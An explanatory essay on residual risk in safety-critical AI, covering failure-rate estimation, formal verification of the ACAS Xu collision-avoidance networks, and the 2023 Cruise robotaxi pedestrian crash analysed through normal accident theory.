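# Residual risk in safety-critical AI: why failures remain and how their frequency is measured

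## What residual risk is and how a failure rate is estimated

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a system's safety measures are in place. Safety engineers apply the idea to aircraft, reactors, railways and cars, none of which is free of risk. Commercial jets are among the most dependable machines in use, but in 2022, even with spare engines, trained crews and inspections, their fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), translate that into one fatal accident for a person who flies every day for about 25,000 years. Machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, now steer cars and read medical scans. The idea of residual risk applies to them too, though their failures arise differently.

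ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures", according to the CCAM Taxonomy's entry *Residual risk* (2024), part of an EU-funded glossary of automated driving. The entry *residual risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has taken measures too. For instance, the maker of a driver-assistance system may count on an attentive driver, so a figure for residual risk is hard to interpret without knowing whether it assumes one.

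Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, while a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) illustrates the difference with a language model that produces biased text. The tendency to produce such text is the hazard. To state the risk, an assessor must also assign a severity ("critical" in the example) and a likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. It adds that AI agents have many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones, so two systems with the same failure rate can carry very different risks. The National Academies define a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. An acceptance criterion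 is such a level, set in advance as a number to test against.

### Reliability and safety

*Systematic Failures and Proability* (Schäbe, 2025) quotes the textbook definition of reliability as the probability that an item performs its required function, under given conditions, for a stated time. This definition doesn't mention harm, so a system can be reliable without being safe. In Khlaaf's driving example, an automated car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn, and it can do so every time while forcing other drivers to brake hard. Keeping those drivers safe takes a separate requirement that limits how sharply the car may make others slow down or swerve.

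Accidents can therefore happen even when no part is broken, a point that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Pan and colleagues give an example from maintenance work: a program retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed in isolation. Conversely, many safe systems contain unreliable parts. Safeguards are added because good design can make a system safer than the model inside it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) suggests that such design may even guarantee safety, but that is too strong, because whatever catches the model's errors has a failure rate of its own.

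The car industry has separate standards for two sources of risk. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers the risk that arises when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. Much of the risk from learned systems falls under ISO 21448.

"Perfect conditions" can mean two things when people ask whether a system would still fail under them. It can mean that the sensors report the world exactly and the brakes or pilots respond as the designers assumed. Any failure that remains then comes from how the system chooses an action based on a correct picture of the world. The phrase can also mean that the developers are competent and have enough time, and that nobody attacks the system. Failures that persist in that case show the limit of what care can achieve. Evidence about how a system performs with perfect equipment doesn't settle whether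 a careful team could prevent its failures, because a careful team can still ship a camera that fogs up, and a hurried team can test in a simulator with flawless sensors.

### Random and systematic faults

Nobody can predict the day a particular relay will wear out, but a manufacturer who has watched thousands of relays can estimate what fraction will fail each year. This kind of fault is called a random hardware fault. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in the specification, design or manufacture, and it causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2015) notes that an engineer can reproduce such a failure by deliberately applying the same conditions. Repair does not help, since a new computer running the same faulty program will fail under the same conditions. Only a change to the design, or to the way people make or use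 the product, removes the cause.

The boundary between random and systematic failures is not always clear. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, objected that the IEC's definition ties random failures to hardware degradation, which makes it unclear how to classify a memory bit flipped by a stray particle. Software is easier to classify because programs do not wear out, and civil aviation has built its practice on this. Its engineers give each piece of hardware a permitted probability of failure. For software, they require a more rigorous development process the worse the consequences of an error would be, but they do not assign a probability that an error remains.

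Learned software has mainly systematic faults too. A network that has finished training is a fixed function, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study of aircraft systems from NASA's Ames Research Center. Give it an identical input and it will return an identical answer, right or wrong, every time. Yet it still has a meaningful probability of failure, because the inputs arrive by chance. Pai's definition adds up the frequencies of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

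failure probability = sum over all inputs x of [1 if the answer to x is wrong, 0 if it is right] × (how often x occurs)

A hypothetical sign detector always fails on two kinds of image and no others: signs against a low sun, which make up 1 in 1,000 of the images it receives, and signs half covered by snow, which make up 1 in 4,000. Its failure probability is 0.001 + 0.00025 = 0.00125, or 1 in 800. The same detector would have a higher failure probability in a snowier place, where more signs would be half covered by snow.

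A failure rate holds only for stated operating conditions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that recognises cats correctly 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. Two testers can honestly report different accuracies for it, 94% on a sample of 900 cats and 100 dogs and 86% on a sample of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions in which they live in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7%.

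Programmers fix ordinary software by finding the faulty line and correcting it, but Wiesbrock points out that a neural network has no such line, only many numerical parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows. The National Academies list several sources of error. Training data has gaps, learning methods favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, and human annotators mislabel images. Networks also pick up accidental cues. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. More fundamentally, the data serves as the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. All of these causes can produce errors without an attacker or a careless developer.

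Not everyone agrees that "systematic" is the right word. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) claims that machine-learning models are stochastic by nature and so suffer from random errors as well. Much of the dispute seems to be about where chance enters. Chance affects the training and the inputs, but a fixed network gives the same answer to the same image. Chatbots are an exception, because their software usually picks words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one later. For a chatbot, the 1 or 0 for each input in Pai's sum becomes a fraction between them. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) gives a similar formula for overall residual risk, an average of the unsafe outcomes over the scenarios that a system meets.

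Khlaaf raises a more serious objection, that measuring the safety of software as though its failures were random is infeasible and distracts engineers from the design flaws that cause them. This is a good argument against treating a neural network like a relay with a known lifetime, but a weaker one against counting failures under stated operating conditions, which measures how often the inputs that trigger failures occur. Khlaaf's own risk table also has a column for likelihood.

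### From counts to rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they occurred. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's test cars in California had 224 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, while those of its competitor Zoox had 58. Waymo's cars also drove far more. Pan and colleagues divide by mileage, which is the exposure here, and get 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox. Zoox's rate was about seven times higher, although Waymo had about four times as many disengagements. Pan and colleagues do not estimate any rate from published collections of AI incidents, because these describe failures but not the amount of use that produced them.

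Exposure can be measured in miles, hours, messages or encounters with a particular hazard, and the unit matters when comparing figures. The National Academies compared the 5% error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems must reach. The gap is enormous in any unit, but the 5% is per photograph, while targets of one in a billion are normally per hour of operation, and a car's camera takes many photographs in an hour.

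Even with the right exposure, an observed rate is partly luck. The usual model for that luck is the Poisson distribution. It rests on two assumptions: the failure rate, written λ, stays constant over the whole exposure, and failures are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely. Cut n miles into a very large number m of tiny stretches, each with a chance λn/m of containing a failure. The chance that every stretch is free of failure is (1 − λn/m) multiplied by itself m times, and as the stretches shrink this approaches e^(−λn). The same reasoning gives the chance of exactly k failures:

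P(k failures) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

Real failure records often violate the Poisson model's assumptions, because failures cluster in a month of heavy rain or after a bad software release. The dispersion ratio, calculated from the scatter of monthly counts around the fitted trend, would be close to 1 if the model held. Pan and colleagues found ratios of 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. With a ratio of 2, the margin of error should be about 1.4 times as wide as the Poisson formula gives.

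What can anyone conclude from a record with no failures at all? The estimated rate is zero, which nobody should believe. A better question is how high the true rate could be before a clean record became implausible. Take "implausible" to mean a chance of 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and λ ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on a failure rate is about 3/n when no failures occur in n units of exposure. A car that has driven 3 million miles without a failure may still have a true rate of one per million miles, because a car with that rate would have such a record about one time in twenty. This does not mean that the true rate is probably near one per million. One failure in the same 3 million miles would raise the bound to about 1.6 per million, and two would raise it to about 2.1.

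By the same rule, supporting a target failure rate by use alone requires a system to run without failure for three times the target interval between failures. For one failure per billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of running one machine. All of those hours must be under the operating conditions that the claim covers and on the same version of the system, since an update may change the rate.

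### Measuring a mitigation

A mitigation is any change meant to lower risk, such as retraining, a software fix or an added safeguard. The direct way to measure its effect is to compare the failure rates before and after it. Suppose a fleet has ten failures in a million miles, its engineers change the software, and it has four failures in the next million. The failure rate fell by 60%, but the drop could be due to chance. If the change had no effect, each of the fourteen failures was equally likely to happen before or after it, and four or fewer would happen after it about 9% of the time. The comparison also assumes that roads, weather and reporting stayed the same. It is barely possible for harms so rare that one or none occurred before the change.

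The other way is to multiply. Engineers estimate how often the hazard arises, then how often the safeguard fails when the hazard does arise, which is its probability of failure on demand:

mitigated frequency = hazard frequency × probability of failure on demand

If a hazard occurs once per 1,000 hours and the safeguard fails 1 time in 100, then 100,000 hours contain about 100 hazards, and the safeguard misses about one of them. The mitigated frequency is therefore one event per 100,000 hours. Designers also work backwards from an allowed frequency to the failure rate a component must meet. Pai describes a system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Its safety analysis allows 4 failures from missed signs in 10,000 flights, and Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for the learned component, partly because an average flight encounters two signs.

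Multiplying the hazard rate by the probability of failure per demand takes much less testing than measuring the failure rate directly. The rule of three works for demands as well as for miles, so about 300 trials without a miss support a failure probability of at most 1 in 100. At one hazard per 1,000 hours, gathering the same evidence in ordinary service would take about 300,000 hours. Testing is faster only because the demands are staged, and the less they resemble real ones, the less reliable the estimate is.

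For a learned safeguard, that resemblance is the difficult part. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, warns in its *Functional Safety Podcast* that the standard calculations of failure on demand cover random hardware faults and give misleading results for systematic faults. A learned safeguard therefore needs a failure rate measured on the kind of input it will face when the hazard arises. The product also leaves out harm the safeguard itself causes, such as when an emergency brake stops the car for no reason. The 1 in 100 also has to hold when the hazard is present, and an average over all conditions does not show whether it does. If fog both causes the hazard and obscures the safeguard's view, a common-cause failure, the safeguard may miss 1 in 5 hazards, and the event would then happen once every 5,000 hours.

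## A collision-avoidance network that failed under ideal assumptions

An aircraft's collision-avoidance system protects it from one hazard, another aircraft on a converging path. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which the ACAS X family of systems is designed to succeed. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) distinguishes ACAS Xa, a drop-in replacement for TCAS that advises pilots to climb or descend, from ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns. A wrong advisory could steer the aircraft towards the other one, known as the intruder.

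Researchers replaced the decision table in an early prototype of ACAS Xu with neural networks and tried to prove that the networks behaved safely. They proved a good deal about how the networks respond to particular situations. In 2022 another team simulated an aircraft that had perfect sensors and followed the networks' instructions exactly, and it still came within collision range of intruding aircraft.

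### Why networks replaced a table

The prototype's designers worked out its decisions in advance. They described an encounter with seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction and heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. They laid a grid over these quantities and used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to score five advisories at each grid point. One advisory, "clear of conflict", means carry on, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the best score.

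The table holds five scores for each of the grid's 120 million points, or 600 million in total. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that this takes over 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned the table by a factor of 180. Older aircraft computers need something smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

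Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, penalising errors more heavily if they underrated the best advisory or overrated another. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, and its best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of the grid's states. It was also fifty times slower than the table, so the team divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one of them runs for any given state.

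The team then simulated 10 million encounters with noisy sensors. With the table, the aircraft came dangerously close in 1.472 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.451 for the final set of networks, which suggests the networks were about as safe as the table. Julian and colleagues cautioned that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

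Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, a solver that can give such guarantees, and tried it on the 45 networks. It checks properties, which are claims that every input in some region produces a certain kind of output. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A region like this contains far more inputs than anyone could test.

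The solver searches the region for an input that violates the property. Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero if it is not (the unit is off). Once the solver sets every unit to on or off, the network reduces to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard technique, can then determine whether any input satisfies the equations and violates the property. If no arrangement of on and off units permits a violation, the property holds for the whole region.

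A made-up network with one input x and two units shows the reasoning. Its output is y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between 0 and 2. The unit max(0, x) always contributes x, because x is never negative in this region. The other unit leaves two cases:

off (x ≤ 1): y = x, which is at most 1

on (x ≥ 1): y = x − (x − 1) = 1

Neither case allows y above 1, so two short calculations settle the question for infinitely many values of x.

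Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to 2^300 cases, more than any computer could check. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Reluplex avoids most of the cases by postponing the choice between on and off. It lets a unit's value temporarily break the on-or-off rule, repairs the violation, and splits into two cases only after the same unit has needed five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which can show that a unit must be on, as with max(0, x) above. Often, after the solver had split on about 10% of the units, the narrowed ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off.

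Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. A third limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on four. A fourth property failed on 35 networks, but the team judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A fifth failed on the one network it applied to. Reluplex found an input for which that network contradicted the table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

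Within the regions they cover, these proofs are much stronger evidence than simulation. Katz and colleagues did not determine whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids collisions.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022) took up that question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. A property of a single output concerns one moment of flight, but whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence. The system issues a new advisory every second, the aircraft turns a little, and the advisory just issued helps to determine which network runs next. The property that forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is ahead ensures that the network advises a turn, but not that the turn goes the right way or starts early enough, or that a later advisory won't undo it.

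Bak and Tran assumed ideal conditions, with exact sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. A real system would have to cope with much worse, so it should at least be safe under these conditions. Any collision must come from the system's decisions.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, which they defined as states where the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. They divided all such states into about 1.27 million small sets, covering every combination of position, speed and heading. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to see in which of those earlier states they would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. They discarded the other states and stepped back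 another second. If no earlier states remained, the collisions in that set could not happen. If the steps reached a separation of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, then an encounter could begin normally and end in a collision.

To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before feeding them to the networks. A collision in this rounded system might not occur in the original, so they replayed the collisions on the original networks. The search usually took less than a minute to find a real collision.

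In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the two still collide. In another, the intruder is catching up from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the system turns it back into that path. Bak and Tran point out that a system can reduce collisions overall and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. A third case lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. The two angles represent the same direction but are numerically as far apart as possible, and Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause of the collision.

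These failures have different causes. The slow aircraft might have escaped if the designers had given the system a longer range, and the jump in angle comes from how they encoded the input. Bak and Tran did not run the original table through the same encounters, so their results do not show how many of the collisions were caused by compressing the table into a network.

They did prove that the rounded system had no collisions when their aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. It covers only the rounded system and checks for collisions only once per second. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the original networks had a collision at 964 feet per second.

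Bak and Tran estimated how often such collisions would occur by running batches of 1.5 million random encounters, a hundred batches with the aircraft at the same altitude and a hundred with their vertical separation shrinking. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 collisions, or about one per 88,000 encounters. The others averaged 0.07, or about one per 21 million. At the lower rate, a tester who ran a single batch would have about a 93% chance of seeing no collision. The rule of three would then give an upper confidence bound of 2 per million, which is valid but about forty times the estimated rate. Random testing also missed less typical collisions. In the 150 million same-altitude encounters, the highest speed at which the aircraft steered by the network collided was 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882.

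None of these figures is a failure rate in service, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole permitted range, and real traffic is not distributed evenly. The backward search shows that a collision is possible and exactly how it happens, but not how often aircraft would meet that way.

### Proofs about real numbers, computers that round

A solver normally models a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. The solver also rounds its own calculations. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error in Reluplex and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct proofs.

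Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They used image classifiers and a verifier that certifies that no small change to a given image will alter the answer. They first dimmed an image until the certificate only just held. Then they found the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and randomly adjusted the pixels by less than a millionth to see whether rounding error would alter it. They tested 64 images with five methods of running the networks on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had certified could not exist. The least precise method, a fast shortcut for graphics chips, accounted for 32 of the 82.

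The 82 cases came from a deliberate attack on borderline images, so they do not imply that a quarter of certificates fail in ordinary use. They do show that a certificate for a network does not automatically cover every program that runs it. Jia and Rinard point out that certifying a slightly larger region than necessary is not a guaranteed fix, because an attacker may be able to design a network that magnifies the error. Exact arithmetic would work in principle, but it is probably too slow, and standard software does not offer it. Verifiers can also allow for the worst possible rounding, but the result then holds only for one way of running the network. Restricting the network to coarse numbers can also eliminate rounding errors. Bak and Tran's method avoids solver errors because it only runs the networks.

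### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 13 tools and 30 sets. The ACAS Xu properties have become routine. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall. Bak and a colleague built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

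The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. One network had 138 million parameters, although its problems concerned small changes to individual images. Other problem sets remain hard. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties for traffic-sign classifiers, and the winner found counterexamples to 36 of them. One set tests robustness in vision transformers, which use the same basic design as chatbots, but its two networks have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

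Some problems now concern whole sequences of decisions, a question Katz and colleagues left open. In one set, a tool must prove that a controlled system stays within its safety limits once it is in a safe state, and the proof must cover every state in a bounded space. Three tools solved all 12 problems. The systems have two to six state variables, and the researchers build the equations of motion into the network that the tools check. A similar set about a small drone uses a second neural network, trained to imitate the drone's motion, in place of the drone, so the proof depends on how well that network matches a real drone.

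Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool, with a bug introduced at the last minute, gave 955 of these answers, and the winning tool gave one. For 2026 the organisers tightened the rules on rounding, so a counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if it exactly violates the property when run on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample could still pass on one computer and fail on another.

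### Guarantees and the real world

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, come closest to the hope that proof could remove residual risk altogether. They expect AI systems to become at least as safety-critical as power grids and other infrastructure, and argue that the safety standards should be at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their system is safe. Their approach needs a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that world model. They argue that the approach is feasible and that the resulting systems could compete with ones that have no guarantees.

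The main objection is that a proof covers only its specification and its world model. Katz and colleagues proved true properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but none of those properties required the aircraft to avoid each other. Bak and Tran did specify avoidance, but in their world model every intruder flies straight, so even their successful proof does not cover an intruder that turns. A more realistic model would cover more cases, but it would be harder to prove anything about it and harder to check it against reality. Supporters can fairly answer that a proof requires its assumptions to be stated, which makes wrong ones easier for others to find than in a simulation whose assumptions are buried in code, though stating the assumptions does not make them true.

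In 2025 *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* proposed a less demanding goal. The paper argues that proving the absence of failure in every scenario is impractical for complex systems on open roads or in homes. Developers should instead prove that the residual risk is below a threshold, and then keep lowering the threshold:

expected failure rate over all scenarios < θ

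Here θ is an acceptance criterion, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft or 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. Some scenarios may end in failure as long as they are rare enough, so developers can use statistical methods such as random sampling. Guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, also allows guarantees in the form of an upper bound on the probability of harm. The 2025 proposal differs in relying less on explicit world models and more on distributions of scenarios, estimated from data where possible. For things that react to the system, such as people who try to defeat its safeguards, the proposal assumes the worst behaviour that is reasonably possible.

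*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) takes a small step in this direction by calculating lower and upper bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. The calculation still concerns single outputs, and it sets aside regions smaller than 10⁻⁵, which is coarse for a harm as rare as a mid-air collision.

With a threshold, developers don't have to prove that every scenario is safe, but they still have to know how often each scenario occurs. In simulations by Julian and colleagues, which included sensor noise, networks of this design had a near-collision in about 1 in 6,900 encounters. In Bak and Tran's same-altitude encounters, with perfect sensors and evenly spread speeds, near-collisions occurred in 1 in 88,000. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000, the networks would fail on the first set of encounters and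 pass on the second.

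## The Cruise pedestrian crash of 2023 and theories of why accidents persist

Bak and Tran gave their simulated aircraft perfect sensors, so every collision came from the system's decisions. By contrast, on 2 October 2023 a driverless car in San Francisco dragged a woman about 20 feet along the road after its software misread the situation. The rule it followed would have been sensible in the situation the software had registered. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled. Engineers who examined the car found no broken part.

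Most of the detail about the crash comes from a review by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed the review with a California regulator, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with the authorities. Stanford CIS (2024), a law school research centre, pointed out that the review is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer, merged the timelines from the two documents to reconstruct the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and advised readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light.

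### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car's software had been tracking her for half a minute. It predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the Cruise car kept accelerating while she crossed its lane. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan now intersected, but the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route.

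The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 miles per hour without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. It carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds and then threw her into the right-hand lane, where she landed about 21 feet in front of the Cruise car, which was moving at 18.4 miles per hour. The Cruise car sped up slightly, and its software sent the first braking command half a second later. It had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact.

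A twentieth of a second later the car started moving again. Cruise's collision software chose a response partly according to where the car had been struck. A frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop, while a side impact allowed the car to pull over out of traffic. The software located the impact using tracking data from just before it. The woman was so close that the laser scanners detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

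Even so, the car should have stayed where it was, because the software had chosen to stop in the outermost lane and the car was already there. But the lane's edge was mislabelled on the car's map, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find another. It reached 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. Her body resisted the motion and made a wheel slip, and a monitor that compares wheel speeds detected the mismatch and triggered a stop, which was complete 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that monitor, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona had connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over.

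### Parts that worked as designed

Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed to the crash. The brakes and steering worked as commanded. Cruise had added the pull-over as a safety feature to keep its cars from sitting in traffic after a collision. The wheel monitor was designed to detect malfunctions in the car, and it limited the woman's injuries only because a trapped person happened to affect the wheels in a similar way. Exponent identified the false detection of a side impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. If the software had avoided either error, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Exponent concluded that it could not assign a single root cause to the incident as a whole.

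Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent estimated that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake. Together these exceed the 2.9 seconds available, so a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had started to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. Its summary nevertheless states that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, two seconds earlier.

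Koopman objects that the review keeps changing its standard of comparison, from a very capable robot to a naive one to an ordinary human driver. He also quotes a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down, whereas the Cruise car sped up by 8 miles per hour while the woman was in its lane. The evidence favours Koopman on this point, since Exponent itself calculated that a car that braked when the Nissan struck her would have stopped in time.

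### How often would it happen again?

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covered the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its engineers reached this estimate after three weeks of reviewing past driving and simulating comparable situations.

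Cruise could not have derived such a figure from its road record. It had driven just over five million miles, and one event in that distance gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about one per million miles, ten times the rate at the pessimistic end of Cruise's range. The record does not rule out the range either. If the true rate were one per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such event in five million miles would be about 39%. At one per 100 million miles, the chance would be about 5%, so Cruise would have been rather unlucky.

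The estimate therefore rests mostly on simulation. In effect, it multiplies the rate at which a car hits someone low on the ground by the rate at which the software then gets the impact wrong, but the filing gives neither rate. The second is especially hard to simulate because it depends on what laser scanners detect of a body a few inches from the car, where they had failed in San Francisco. Real examples were scarce. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, counted five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. A fleet with hundreds of millions of driverless miles, such as Waymo's today, could check an estimate like this directly.

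Even a correct estimate would cover only one fault. Suppose a car's software had twenty unrelated faults, each of which caused a serious event once per 100 million miles. The chance of at least one such event within five million miles would be about 63%. The company could truthfully describe the first fault it found as extremely rare and fix it, but nineteen others would remain. A larger fleet would also encounter rare faults sooner. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

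### What became of Cruise

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise staff tried to show regulators the full video that day, but poor internet connections interfered, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the staff meant to mislead regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere two days later.

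Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month. Cruise's operating losses since 2016 had by then passed $10 billion, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. GM moved part of the team to Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system, and plans a 2028 version that will let drivers take their eyes off the road, as Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports.

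Cruise wrote a fix and stated that the updated car would have stayed still after the 2 October collision, but this covers only one replayed case. The driverless fleet never returned to service, so nobody measured how often such failures would occur with the fix.

### Perrow: some accidents are built into the system

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. It has tight coupling when one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. In a system with both,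 small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may be rare. Adding safeguards does not reliably prevent them, because each one adds parts and interactions, and a single condition may defeat several safeguards at once.

Much of the Cruise crash fits this description. A leg at an odd angle and a wrong label on a map were unrelated until they combined to move the car. Cruise employees called the sequence an "insane hypothetical". The events were also tightly coupled, since the car moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped and the remote staff connected too late.

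Perrow also described a dilemma for whoever runs such a system. Complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling requires responses fixed in advance. In the Cruise crash, the company had fixed its response in advance, although the situation needed someone on the spot.

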